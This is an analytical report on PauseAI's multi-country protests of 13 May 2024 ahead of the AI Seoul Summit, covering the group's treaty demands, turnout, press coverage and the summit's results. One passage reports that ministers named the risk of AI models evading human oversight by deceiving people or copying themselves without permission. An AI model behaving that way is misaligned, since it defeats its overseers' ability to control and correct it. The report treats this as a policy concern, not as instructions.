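# PauseAI's protests of 13 May 2024 before the AI Seoul Summit

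## Why PauseAI aimed its protests at AI summits

On 13 May 2024, eight days before the AI Seoul Summit opened, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries, by its own count. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. The summit was the second in a series of intergovernmental meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026. The protesters wanted their ministers to attend the Seoul meeting and begin negotiating a treaty there. PauseAI had planned its protests and lobbying around such meetings since its first weeks, hoping governments would use one to open treaty talks.

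### Origins and demand

Joep Meindertsma, the Dutch chief executive of the software firm Ontola, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to the group's *About Us* page. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, a Politico report of 24 May (Volpicelli, 2023), dates the launch to April. Meindertsma had worried about AI since hearing a talk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he set up a group on the messaging app Discord, then put his job on hold to organise full time.

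The group's central demand is an internationally agreed pause in training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, until developers can show that these models are safe. The pause would not affect most other uses of AI. The group makes this demand because it fears that a system more capable than people, and outside their control, could end humanity.

On 23 May 2023, five PauseAI members protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, one with a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable." They targeted Microsoft because it had invested heavily in OpenAI. Volpicelli reported that the group's Discord had about 140 members. Meindertsma told him that most of them had a background in AI safety or worked in technology. One of the five protesters worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats to human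 survival. PauseAI now describes Brussels as its first public action, although its list of past protests includes earlier ones in London (Google DeepMind, from 19 May) and San Francisco (OpenAI, 20 May).

The movement has since grown into a network of volunteers, national chapters and local groups. PauseAI US, directed by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation. PauseAI has had little money throughout, and in 2026 it reported having spent $600,000 since 2023.

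### The argument from race to summit

The Brussels protesters were already asking for a summit. In its press release for that day, PauseAI (2023) argued that governments must impose a pause because AI companies are competing to build the strongest systems. A company that stops alone loses its position, and none seems willing to do so. PauseAI argued that a government imposing a pause alone faces the same difficulty, because each country has reasons not to go first. It concluded that the pause must be international, which requires governments to meet.

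In a later version of the argument, *Why we need AI Safety Summits*, PauseAI added a step missing from the press release. It argued that an international agreement means a treaty, which requires countries "to meet in person and negotiate," and concluded that a summit is the only way to achieve a true pause.

The first half of this is a familiar collective-action argument, and it is hard to fault if the danger is real and the companies will not stop by themselves. The last step is weaker, and "only way" is an overstatement. Governments usually negotiate treaties over months or years, through officials with a mandate to draft them, and a two-day gathering of ministers can at most start that work or endorse its result. The race argument also implies that both the United States and China must join the treaty, because the race would continue if either stayed out, whatever the other signatories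 did.

PauseAI offers two precedents. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out chlorofluorocarbons and other substances that were destroying the ozone layer. Under the Stockholm Convention of 2001, they banned or severely restricted several long-lived pollutants, including PCBs and DDT. The parallel with AI is that in both cases the harm crossed borders, scientists raised the alarm, and no country could solve the problem alone.

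The treaties otherwise differ from a proposed AI pause in many ways. They cover named chemicals whose damage scientists had already observed, whereas the negotiators of a pause would have to set limits on a fast-changing technology based on a forecast. States also see more military and economic advantage in leading on AI than they ever did with refrigerants. And the diplomats who wrote both agreements met for that purpose, under the United Nations Environment Programme. Karmactive reported that Meindertsma has also cited the treaty ban on blinding laser weapons. That ban is arguably a closer parallel in timing, since states agreed to it in 1995, before such weapons were in wide use, but it is narrow and covers a weapon with almost no commercial value.

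### The "five weeks" claim

PauseAI has written that its primary goal was to convince one government to organise a summit, and that Britain announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest." Readers could easily infer that the protest caused the announcement, though PauseAI does not quite say so.

The first error is the five-week interval. Britain announced its summit on 7 June 2023, 15 days after the Brussels protest and 19 days after the earliest London date on PauseAI's list. Five weeks before the announcement was 3 May, about when Meindertsma was starting the group, so whoever wrote the sentence may have counted from the founding.

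Others had called for an AI summit before PauseAI held its first protest. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on developing powerful AI. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), twelve Members of the European Parliament took note of that letter and called on Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, to convene a "high-level global Summit" on AI. A wire report in the Inquirer, *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI* (2023), dates their appeal to 17 April, a month before that protest.

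Britain seems to have decided in May 2023 to host a summit. On 24 May, the day after the Brussels protest, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) mentions existential threats and possible avenues for international collaboration, but no summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak invited the three men to a summit that Britain was already planning for November. These sources may have run two conversations together, because in their account Sunak also asks why the executives had signed a declaration ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and that declaration came out only the following week. The account of the invitation has some support from the Daily Mail's *Sunak and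 Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023), which reported three days after the meeting that Sunak's own MPs were pressing him to host an annual international summit.

In its announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the UK Government cited Sunak's talks with the other G7 leaders at Hiroshima, the Downing Street meeting and the experts' warning of the week before, but did not mention any protest. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave MPs a more technical reason in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said companies were about to release models that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, and nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. Clifford told ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, that Sunak saw a limited window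 to act and thought Britain was small and nimble enough to use it.

ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reported less flattering explanations for the summit: researchers and civil society leaders thought Sunak was courting technology companies, and observers saw a bid for influence after Brexit. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the twelve European signatories, said Sunak had sounded the alarm in earnest only after the March open letter.

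People were already discussing the idea of a summit before PauseAI's first protest, and its advocates included members of Sunak's own party. The protests may have had some small influence on the decision to hold one, but the order of events gives PauseAI no good claim to credit for it.

### The first trial, October 2023

Once Britain had committed to hosting the summit, PauseAI turned to what the summit should do. At a London protest in June 2023, it urged Sunak to "lead by example" and pause the development of more dangerous systems in the UK before other governments arrived (PauseAI, 2023). On 21 October, eleven days before the summit, PauseAI organised a larger protest in several countries at once, which became the model for May 2024.

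The number of countries that took part is uncertain. On its web page for the day, PauseAI (2023) listed seven cities in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. In the press release on the same page, it announced protests in eight countries, adding Berlin and Jerusalem and leaving out Boston. Another group, Align the World, organised the Ottawa event. PauseAI expected the largest protest yet for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin", but no total turnout for the day is available.

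PauseAI demanded that policymakers forbid companies from building a superintelligence. It wanted the rules to apply before training starts because it believed that a capability is very hard to contain once it exists. It also asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, and summit invitees to put safety above economic growth. PauseAI already knew that the hosts disagreed, since its own press release quoted Clifford's view that a pause "would be premature" and his expectation that the summit would produce no "hard controls".

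Some detail is available only for the San Francisco protest, which Elmore organised. It was her second. She recalled in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that her first had been at Meta's building in the city, against the open release of large language models. The day after the October protest, she said each event cost around $2,000, not counting her salary, and called them "pretty successful already" for that amount. She based this mostly on the good press coverage of the Meta protest. Coverage of the October protest had not yet appeared, and she expected much of the benefit to come from sharing photographs and video.

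One participant was less enthusiastic. He put the turnout at 30 to 40 people and said he already knew about 80 per cent of them from the Bay Area's AI safety circles and neighbouring communities. He guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by had noticed the protesters in two hours, but he saw no sign yet of an independent protest movement. He also disputed the cost, arguing that counting the protesters' time at $100 an hour or more would bring it above $10,000. Others replied that few of the protesters would have spent a Saturday earning money. The participant said he did not know whether the protest had achieved anything.

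### Bletchley Park and the Declaration

On 1 November, the first day of the summit, PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park itself and, in a press release, again called for a halt to dangerous AI development (PauseAI, 2023). The delegates probably saw little of the protest. In *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, Rowley (2023) wrote that high metal fences and road blocks kept her too far away to see the grass. Her report, for a London local newspaper, included a picture of the protesters. No count of the Bletchley protesters is available either.

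Inside, all 28 countries attending, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of frontier AI. They acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models (quoted in TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit*) and named problems of control among the risks. They also agreed to produce a shared scientific report, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Separately, a smaller group of governments and nine leading developers agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release. Clifford told MPs that in the summer he would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda.

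In *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, a draft written before the Seoul summit, PauseAI called the Declaration "an important first step, yet it is far from enough" and repeated that it wanted a binding treaty to pause frontier development. Compared with the October demands, the summit that issued the Declaration had produced an acknowledgement of the danger and some voluntary testing, but nobody had opened negotiations on a pause.

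The most useful result for PauseAI's strategy was perhaps that governments had agreed to meet again, in South Korea after about six months and in France after about a year, which gave the group dates to organise around. Clifford's remarks to ChinaTalk were less encouraging. He said the organisers had always expected the global part of Bletchley to be "thin", and he was unsure whether China, by then more confident of its own AI industry, would have agreed even to that much if the meeting had taken place in May 2024.

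### What was known about Seoul

In its draft, PauseAI proposed that delegates to the next summit study AI safety before they came, spend the first few days there learning about subjects such as neural networks and the difficulty of aligning AI systems with human intentions, and then negotiate a treaty.

The Korean plans were much smaller. South Korea had agreed to host a "mini virtual summit" to follow up on the Declaration, and for months PauseAI could learn little more about its scope. In April 2024 the British government announced the meeting for 21 and 22 May, with leaders conferring online on the first day and ministers meeting in Seoul on the second. PauseAI thought the format unambitious, and it didn't suit the group's argument, which relied on governments negotiating in person. The group also understood that some ministers were not planning to attend.

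## The protests of 13 May 2024: places, demands, turnout and press coverage

PauseAI held its protests on Monday 13 May, nine days before ministers were due to meet in Seoul. An early draft of its event page listed the day as Saturday, probably because someone had adapted it from the page for the October 2023 protest, which was on a Saturday. PauseAI wanted officials to notice the protests, so a weekday suited it because government offices were open, but people with jobs would find it harder to attend. The organisers in Portland, Oregon, planned to start at 5:45 p.m.

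### Where the protests took place

Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported protests in thirteen countries and named six: the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. PauseAI's *About Us* page and Wikipedia's *PauseAI* give the same total and the same six countries in the same order, which suggests a common origin. PauseAI may have supplied the list to TIME, or copied it from the magazine later. Either way, the three accounts probably repeat a single count, and Gordon, who covered the London protest for TIME, could not have checked the other twelve countries in person. None of the three accounts names the other seven countries, so it is unclear whether the Netherlands, where PauseAI began, was one of them.

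DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reported protests in 14 cities, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. People also protested in San Francisco, so 14 cities is compatible with 13 countries only if every country except the United States had a single protest city. According to Wikipedia, the San Francisco protesters held signs reading "When in doubt, pause" and "Quit your job at OpenAI ...". The Wikipedia article cites four references together for that passage, so it is hard to tell which one is the source for the signs.

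At least one group planned a protest in a third American city, Portland. *PauseAI Protest*, an invitation from the local club Portland Effective Altruism and Rationality, called the event the second international PauseAI protest. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The club planned to make signs in the lobby of an apartment building on a university campus, march to Pioneer Square, protest for an hour and march back for a debrief and optional drinks. It asked everyone to follow PauseAI's code of conduct, including its rules on nonviolence and obeying the law. If the event went ahead, either one of the totals was slightly off or whoever compiled the city count left Portland out.

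| Country | City | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | London | Gordon, who reported from the protest; DailyAI |
| United States | New York | DailyAI |
| United States | San Francisco | Wikipedia; also on PauseAI's draft list |
| United States | Portland, Oregon | Announcement by Portland Effective Altruism and Rationality; no confirmation |
| Australia | Sydney | DailyAI; Gordon names the country |
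| Brazil | São Paulo | DailyAI; Gordon names the country |
| Germany | Berlin planned | Gordon names the country; the city is only on PauseAI's draft list |
| Norway | Unknown | Gordon names the country |
| Seven others | Unknown | Included only in the total of thirteen |

The Australian chapter's activity log on the PauseAI website records no protest in Sydney, or anything else, in 2024. This is weak evidence against a Sydney protest, because the log is unreliable for the early years. It dates a protest at a Melbourne talk by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to February 2023, three months before PauseAI existed. PauseAI's index of its own pages dates that protest to 16 June.

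### What the protesters asked for

In its draft event page, PauseAI repeated its three requests from October. It asked policymakers to ban the building of superintelligence, companies to publicly support a pause in principle, and summit guests to put safety before economic growth and "be the adult in the room". It wanted policymakers to enforce the ban through regulation and restrictions on the specialised chips that developers need for training. It also wanted companies that had signed warnings about AI to say that they would rather not build the technology if that were a viable option.

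The request to companies was the most modest and perhaps the most practical. PauseAI accepted that developers felt trapped in a race, so it asked them for a public statement of conditional support rather than asking any of them to stop alone. Such a statement would have required little of a company, governments could have cited it when proposing a treaty, and anyone could have checked whether a company had made it. The request to summit guests was much vaguer, with no text to sign or measure to adopt. Many of those guests would have been policymakers, so the firmer request for a ban also applied to them.

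To support these requests, PauseAI wrote that AI destroying humanity was "not only possible but also likely", citing average estimates of between 9 and 40 per cent. These are all below 50 per cent, so "likely" is an overstatement, but even a 9 per cent chance of extinction would justify drastic action. PauseAI also cited surveys in which more than 70 per cent of people wanted to slow AI down and more than 60 per cent wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. If those surveys were right, much of the public already agreed with the group, and it mainly needed leaders to act.

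That fits the aim DailyAI quoted from PauseAI's website, which was to convince "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" going to Seoul that only they could fix the problem. The plan depended on ministers attending, and DailyAI reported that several participants had already pulled out.

DailyAI also described a more concrete goal for the summit. PauseAI wanted governments to set up an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to Wikipedia, PauseAI's wider proposal would also allow developers to train a general AI system only if they could guarantee its safety, and to deploy it only if it had no dangerous capabilities.

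Under any pause treaty, each country would suspect the others of training models in secret, and an agency of this kind would address that problem. But ministers could have created the agency PauseAI wanted and still refused its central demand, a pause. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear power as well as inspecting it, and states did not have to give up reactors to join. DailyAI pointed out that Altman had proposed a similar body, while his company went on developing stronger models.

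Press accounts of that demand differed. DailyAI described it as a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Gordon wrote in TIME that the protesters wanted governments to freeze the development of new cutting-edge models and let it continue only if companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations. That is much milder than PauseAI's actual demand for proof of safety before training, which no developer had an accepted way to provide. A company can agree to a test without passing it, and at Bletchley Park nine leading developers had already agreed that governments would test their next models before release. A reader of TIME might reasonably have thought that the companies had agreed to most of what the protesters wanted.

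### The protest in London

The only detailed account is of the London protest. Gordon found about 20 people outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy. The department was a sensible target because Britain was co-hosting the summit with South Korea, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The protesters chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" and "whose future? our future", hoping policymakers would take notice.

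Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, argued in a speech that AI companies had shown they were untrustworthy through their treatment of workers and by "literally stealing" other people's work to put into their models. Someone could share his complaint about what companies had already done without believing that AI might end humanity.

Tara Steele, a freelance writer of blogs and search-engine content, told Gordon she was protesting mainly because she feared what later AI models might do. She was also sad that demand for freelance work had fallen dramatically since ChatGPT came out, because she loved writing. She said warnings from leading researchers and the heads of AI companies were not reaching the general public, and she wanted to inform the public at least as much as the ministers for whom PauseAI had designed the day.

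Anthony Bailey carried a sign that read "The human race is Russian roulette". He accepted that new AI systems could bring benefits, but worried that the systems people could most easily lose control of are also among the most profitable, so companies will build them unless dissuaded. PauseAI's *About Us* page now lists an Anthony Bailey, presumably the same man, as head of its software team.

A pause would have dealt directly with Bailey's fear and Steele's main one, since both were about models that did not yet exist. It would not have brought back the work Steele had lost to ChatGPT, which was already on the market, or paid anyone whose writing had been used to train a model. A movement can gain supporters by welcoming people with such grievances, but it may struggle to keep them if its only demand does not address those grievances. None of the three people Gordon quoted seems to have come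 only because of jobs or copyright, though three people are too few to say much about the rest of the group.

### How many people came

Gordon's "20 or so" is the only turnout figure available for any site on 13 May. She was there as a journalist, so her figure is more trustworthy than an organiser's estimate. She did not say whether it was a peak, but it seems to describe the size of the group at one moment, and the day's total could have been somewhat higher if people came and went. In October 2023, a participant commenting under *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* put the turnout in San Francisco at 30 to 40.

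No organisers' total is available for turnout or media reach. PauseAI's *About Us* page has one line on the protests, which gives only the number of countries. In March 2026, its index of pages included the event page for 13 May but no account of how the protests went. The same index included a write-up of a 2026 London march, at which PauseAI put the turnout at around 500. PauseAI may have reported that turnout because it was proud of the larger number, or the volunteer group may have had nobody to collect counts from every site in 2024.

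The number of countries is a poor guide to total turnout, because each country counts once however many people protested there. Protests in thirteen countries could have involved a few dozen people or many more. Multiplying London's figure of 20 by 13 or 14 would also be unreliable, because London may not have been typical. PauseAI had been active there for a year, and between May and July 2023 it had announced protests at Google DeepMind, Parliament Square, the government's Office for AI and, twice, the Foreign Office. A city holding its first protest might have drawn far fewer people, while San Francisco, with its large AI industry, might have drawn more.

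The count measures how many countries had at least one person willing to organise a protest. This had some value for PauseAI's plan, because a treaty needs many governments and a minister is more likely to care about a protest at home than about a bigger one abroad. But a handful of protesters gives a minister little reason to think that votes are at stake. The surveys PauseAI cited might have helped to show that they were, but telling a pollster that AI should slow down takes much less commitment than standing outside a ministry on a Monday.

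### What the press reported

TIME published Gordon's report on the evening of the protest, and it was probably the most valuable coverage of the day for PauseAI. She let the protesters explain themselves at length and included expert opinion on their fears. She quoted a report commissioned by the US government and published that March, which said advanced AI could destabilise global security in ways comparable to the introduction of nuclear weapons. She also noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers known as the godfathers of deep learning, thought human extinction was a real risk. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, disagreed and thought that people were exploiting fear of the technology. Gordon quoted no minister or official, although the protesters were trying to reach them, and she did not discuss whether the Seoul summit could produce a treaty.

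DailyAI gave more space to the summit and was more sceptical about the tactic. It asked whether placards and leaflets could persuade world leaders. It noted that protests had led to action on genetically modified food, nuclear weapons and climate change, but argued that leaders accept those dangers more widely than the dangers of AI, whose benefits people were already enjoying. The example of genetically modified food counts against this argument, because campaigners won tight restrictions in Europe although most scientific bodies considered the approved crops safe to eat. A protest movement therefore does not always need expert or official agreement first, though the European campaign did need far more support than PauseAI had in May 2024.

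OpenAI released GPT-4o on the same day as the protests. DailyAI described it as a faster and more powerful version of GPT-4, which would make it the kind of model that the protesters wanted nobody to train. PauseAI had picked the date because it was close to the summit, so the overlap was probably a coincidence, and it is hard to say whether it helped or hurt PauseAI. The release must have taken up much of technology reporters' attention that day, but in San Francisco it also gave them a reason to mention the protest. Wikipedia's references include a report of 13 May by the public broadcaster KQED, whose headline mentioned OpenAI's "big update" first and the protesters second, and an item from the television station ABC7 the next day, whose headline was about GPT-4o alone.

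After describing the protests, Wikipedia mentions that Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI two days later. He had led the company's team working on how to control systems more capable than people. There is no evidence that his resignation was connected to the San Francisco protest, where a sign urged OpenAI's staff to quit. Leike explained his departure by saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at the company.

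Coverage outside Britain and the United States is harder to find. PauseAI's press page lists articles from the Netherlands and France, including 2024 pieces in NRC and Le Monde, but does not identify any as a report on the 13 May protests. No local report from Germany, Norway, Brazil or Australia is available. The press page is incomplete, since it omits Gordon's article, and it gives no audience figures.

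In its list of press coverage, PauseAI labels seven entries as coverage of the February 2024 protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, including reports by Bloomberg, VentureBeat and the Japanese broadcaster NHK. It labels hardly any as coverage of the May protests, which took place in thirteen countries. Even allowing for gaps in the labelling, holding protests in many countries does not seem to have brought a matching increase in press attention. The February protest targeted a famous company over a specific grievance, OpenAI's decision to relax its ban on military uses of its models. In May the protesters were asking for a treaty from a summit that had not yet begun, which gave local newspapers much less to report.

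## What the Seoul summit produced and how the organisers judged it

The Seoul summit ended on 22 May 2024 with three statements by governments and a set of promises by companies. None was a binding treaty or imposed a pause.

### What governments agreed

On 21 May, the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration in an online session. The full text, in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is mostly general. The leaders said that safety, innovation and inclusivity were related goals, supported one another's work on AI safety and looked forward to the next summit in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* found that they mainly repeated what governments had promised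 at Bletchley Park.

In an annex, the same leaders declared a "shared ambition" to form an international network of their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They listed steps the institutes might take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring accidents and exchanging tests, but made none of them mandatory. The network was much weaker than the inspection agency PauseAI wanted, since the British institute, for example, could test a model only if the company agreed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised that arrangement a few days earlier, as Computer Weekly reported.

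On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement that came closer to PauseAI's concerns. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, with the "ambition" of developing proposals before the French summit.

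*New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, which the British government published the same day, described this more boldly, as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers had promised only to work on proposals, not to adopt a threshold or stop a company that crossed one. The work could still have been useful to PauseAI, because a pause treaty would need a similar line between permitted and forbidden models.

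China joined the discussions in Seoul on the second day but did not sign the ministerial statement. The hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, so it was not in a position to sign the leaders' documents. A pause would need both China and the United States, so in this respect Seoul was a step back from the Bletchley Declaration, which both had signed.

### What the companies promised

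Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

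The companies' commitments include a promise to pause under certain conditions, which comes closer to PauseAI's demand than anything the governments signed. The main difference is that PauseAI wants developers to show that a model is safe before they train it, while the commitments let a company proceed unless its own assessment puts the risk above a threshold. The company sets that threshold itself, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". It can also change its approach later if it publicly explains why, and it faces no penalty for breaking the promise.

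The commitments also do little about the race between companies. Each signatory made promises about its own models, so a company that stopped would have no assurance that its competitors would stop too. On 13 May, PauseAI had asked the companies to state that they would support a general pause in principle, but they did not do so.

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said the companies had committed to thresholds of risk beyond which they "won't release their models". She left out the promise about development, which matters more to people who think a model could be dangerous before its release. Yoshua Bengio told Tech Monitor that the commitments were an important step towards international governance but would "obviously" need regulation as well.

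### Whether the protests affected attendance

PauseAI had reason to worry about ministers' attendance. Two weeks before the protests, Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024) reported that far fewer leaders and ministers would take part than at Bletchley Park. Canada and the Netherlands said they would not attend, Brazil was undecided, and the EU's three main technology commissioners did not plan to attend.

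The British government later published a list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), with 20 governments on it. The table compares that list with the plans Reuters described individually for five countries.

| Country | Plan on 29 April | On participants list | Signed ministerial statement | Protest on 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Not attending | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Netherlands | Not attending | No | Yes | Unknown |
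| Brazil | Undecided | No | No | Yes |
| Switzerland | Sending an ambassador | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| United States | Sending representatives | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of these countries, only Canada seems to have changed its position in the direction PauseAI wanted. According to his office, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau endorsed the Seoul Declaration at the summit and promoted his government's spending on AI, including $50 million for a Canadian safety institute. But the leaders met online, so Trudeau could take part with little effort, and in April his government may have meant only that nobody would travel to Seoul. It is also unclear whether anyone protested in Canada on 13 May.

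Brazil is a better test because its government was still undecided in late April. DailyAI reported a protest in São Paulo on 13 May, but Brazil is neither on the list of participants nor among the signatories. The likely reason, which its government had already given Reuters, is that Brazil was hosting a G20 event in the same week, and a protest could have done little to change that.

The Dutch signature is harder to interpret. Eight of the 27 countries that signed the ministerial statement, including the Netherlands, are missing from the participants list. Either governments could sign without attending or the list is incomplete. The official programme, whose main title is also *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes a ministers' session with representatives of 30 countries, which gives some reason to think the list is incomplete.

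The list also names only governments, so it does not show how many ministers came. It includes Switzerland, which in April planned to send an ambassador. No source connects any government's decision to the protests, and PauseAI does not claim to have changed one.

### Whether treaty negotiations began

PauseAI clearly failed in its other aim, to get treaty negotiations started. The official programme had no item on a treaty or a pause. In the leaders' session, selected participants were to report on how they were keeping the promises made at Bletchley Park. The ministers then had one session on safety, covering the work of the institutes and the interim scientific report, and another on the wider effects of AI, such as energy use, lost jobs and misinformation.

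A sympathetic minister could have raised a treaty in the safety session, but this seems unlikely to have led to negotiations. Officials normally settle the agenda and most of the text of such meetings well in advance, and they had probably done most of that work by 13 May. The protest organisers would have had a better chance of influencing it in the winter, when they were still struggling to find out what the summit would cover.

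### Two readings of the summit

Outside PauseAI, opinions of the Seoul summit were divided. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a favourable account in *The AI Seoul Summit*, concluding that the meeting had kept up the momentum from Bletchley Park and produced at least two substantive results. Japan, South Korea and Canada were setting up safety institutes to join the British and American ones, and governments had agreed that the institutes should cooperate. CSIS conceded that attendance was down and press coverage a bit lower, as one would expect of a "mini summit". It also saw some merit in the complaint that adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda had diluted the focus on safety.

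Ramage (2024) went further in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, writing that a common intergovernmental framework might be starting to take shape. He wrote for the Korea Economic Institute of America, which is registered in the United States as an agent of a South Korean public corporation, so a favourable review of a Korean summit is not surprising. The British defence think tank RUSI also judged, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), that Seoul had advanced the aims set at Bletchley Park.

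Press reports were more pessimistic. Fast Company headlined its article *The global AI safety movement is already dead*, a conclusion it drew mainly from the shorter guest list. Igor Szpotakowski, an AI law researcher at Newcastle University, told the magazine that the British and South Korean governments did not seem influential enough to attract other leaders. Semafor also took the summit's size as a sign of "diminishing interest in safety".

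These reports are weaker evidence than they appear. Fast Company published its article in the week of the summit, before the ministers had met, and still listed Canada as absent. Semafor quoted that article to support its own view, so the two are not independent. Fast Company was right that interest in a single global agreement was fading, but attendance is poor evidence of whether governments were building the capacity to test models, which was CSIS's main focus.

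The disagreement was not very important for PauseAI, because even on the CSIS reading, governments had made progress on research and testing while leaving companies free to continue developing AI. People who think there is time to develop better tests would regard that as a good start, but those who expect dangerous systems within a few years would worry that the tests will arrive too late, or that no government will have the power to act on the results.

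### PauseAI's verdict

PauseAI assessed the summit in the autumn of 2024 on its page about summits, where it listed two results from Seoul, the company commitments and the statement by 27 countries. It expected the companies to publish "RSPs", or responsible scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a developer will add as its models become more capable. It added that "Previous voluntary commitments were ignored." It did not mention the companies' promise to stop developing a model whose risks they could not control, although this was the part of the agreement closest to PauseAI's own demand.

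The complaint about earlier promises has some support. Computer Weekly cited a Politico report that three of four leading developers had not given the British government the access to unreleased models agreed at Bletchley Park. "Ignored" is too strong if the fourth had provided access, but a testing scheme that most of the main companies can decline to join is a weak safeguard. The Seoul commitments were easier to check in one respect, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, but it would be much harder to check whether the company followed it.

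PauseAI also thought it "increasingly unlikely" that the next summit, in Paris, would lead to the regulation it wanted. France had postponed the summit from November 2024 to February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit, and PauseAI had heard that safety would be only one of five tracks. Anne Bouverot, who was leading the preparations, had dismissed "alarmist discourse" and compared fears about AI to the Y2K computer scare. PauseAI's prediction proved correct. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a marked shift from safety towards innovation, investment and AI adoption.

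PauseAI was slightly more hopeful about two meetings in San Francisco in November 2024, one for the new network of institutes and one for companies and researchers working on safety frameworks. It suggested that officials disappointed by the French plans might have wanted a real safety summit. But the meetings were about research and technical standards. China was not a member of the network, and PauseAI called its absence a missed opportunity.

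On the same page, PauseAI still said that a summit was "the only way to achieve a true pause". This is logically consistent with the rest of its verdict, since a summit could be necessary for a pause even if most summits fail to produce one, and broken voluntary promises are a reason to want a binding treaty.

The claim is ambiguous about what "a summit" means. If it means any meeting where governments negotiate a treaty, the claim is almost true by definition, but it gives no reason to organise protests around the next meeting in the existing series. If it means that series, PauseAI's own forecast for Paris counts against the claim. That series also produced the voluntary commitments, and its hosts moved further from PauseAI's position each time.

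PauseAI could have resolved this by asking for a separate conference with a mandate, agreed beforehand, to negotiate a treaty. That would have been close to its original aim of persuading one government to host a summit. Such a conference would need governments that already wanted a treaty, so most of the persuasion would have to happen at home and between summits.

### Meindertsma on protests and lobbying

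Meindertsma already believed that work of this kind was more productive than protesting. He said so on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a reply on *Yanni Kyriacos's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts by an Australian AI safety organiser. Kyriacos had argued that nobody was turning public support for AI regulation into direct pressure on politicians, and that PauseAI seemed to concentrate on protests and the media.

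Meindertsma answered that protests were the most visible part of PauseAI's work but only a small part, and that "we actually had most results through invisible volunteer lobbying". He had spent far more of his own time writing to and meeting politicians and journalists. He had also built a tool and run workshops to help volunteers write to their representatives. In his view, protests brought attention and new volunteers, some of whom became lobbyists. He said they also made it easier to get meetings, because politicians recognised PauseAI's name and could see that it represented a larger group. He noted that Greenpeace had combined protests and lobbying for decades.

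He wrote this no later than July 2024, and possibly before 13 May, so it may not be a judgment on those protests. He gave no examples of the results he had in mind.

The best evidence in the thread comes from Kyriacos, who sent 19 emails to Australian politicians and got four meetings. Each of the four politicians agreed to do something small. One, the Assistant Minister for Defence, said he would write to the minister responsible for AI in support of an Australian safety institute. Another participant pointed to a campaigner who had held roughly 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with US congressional staff in May and June 2023, also after sending unsolicited emails.

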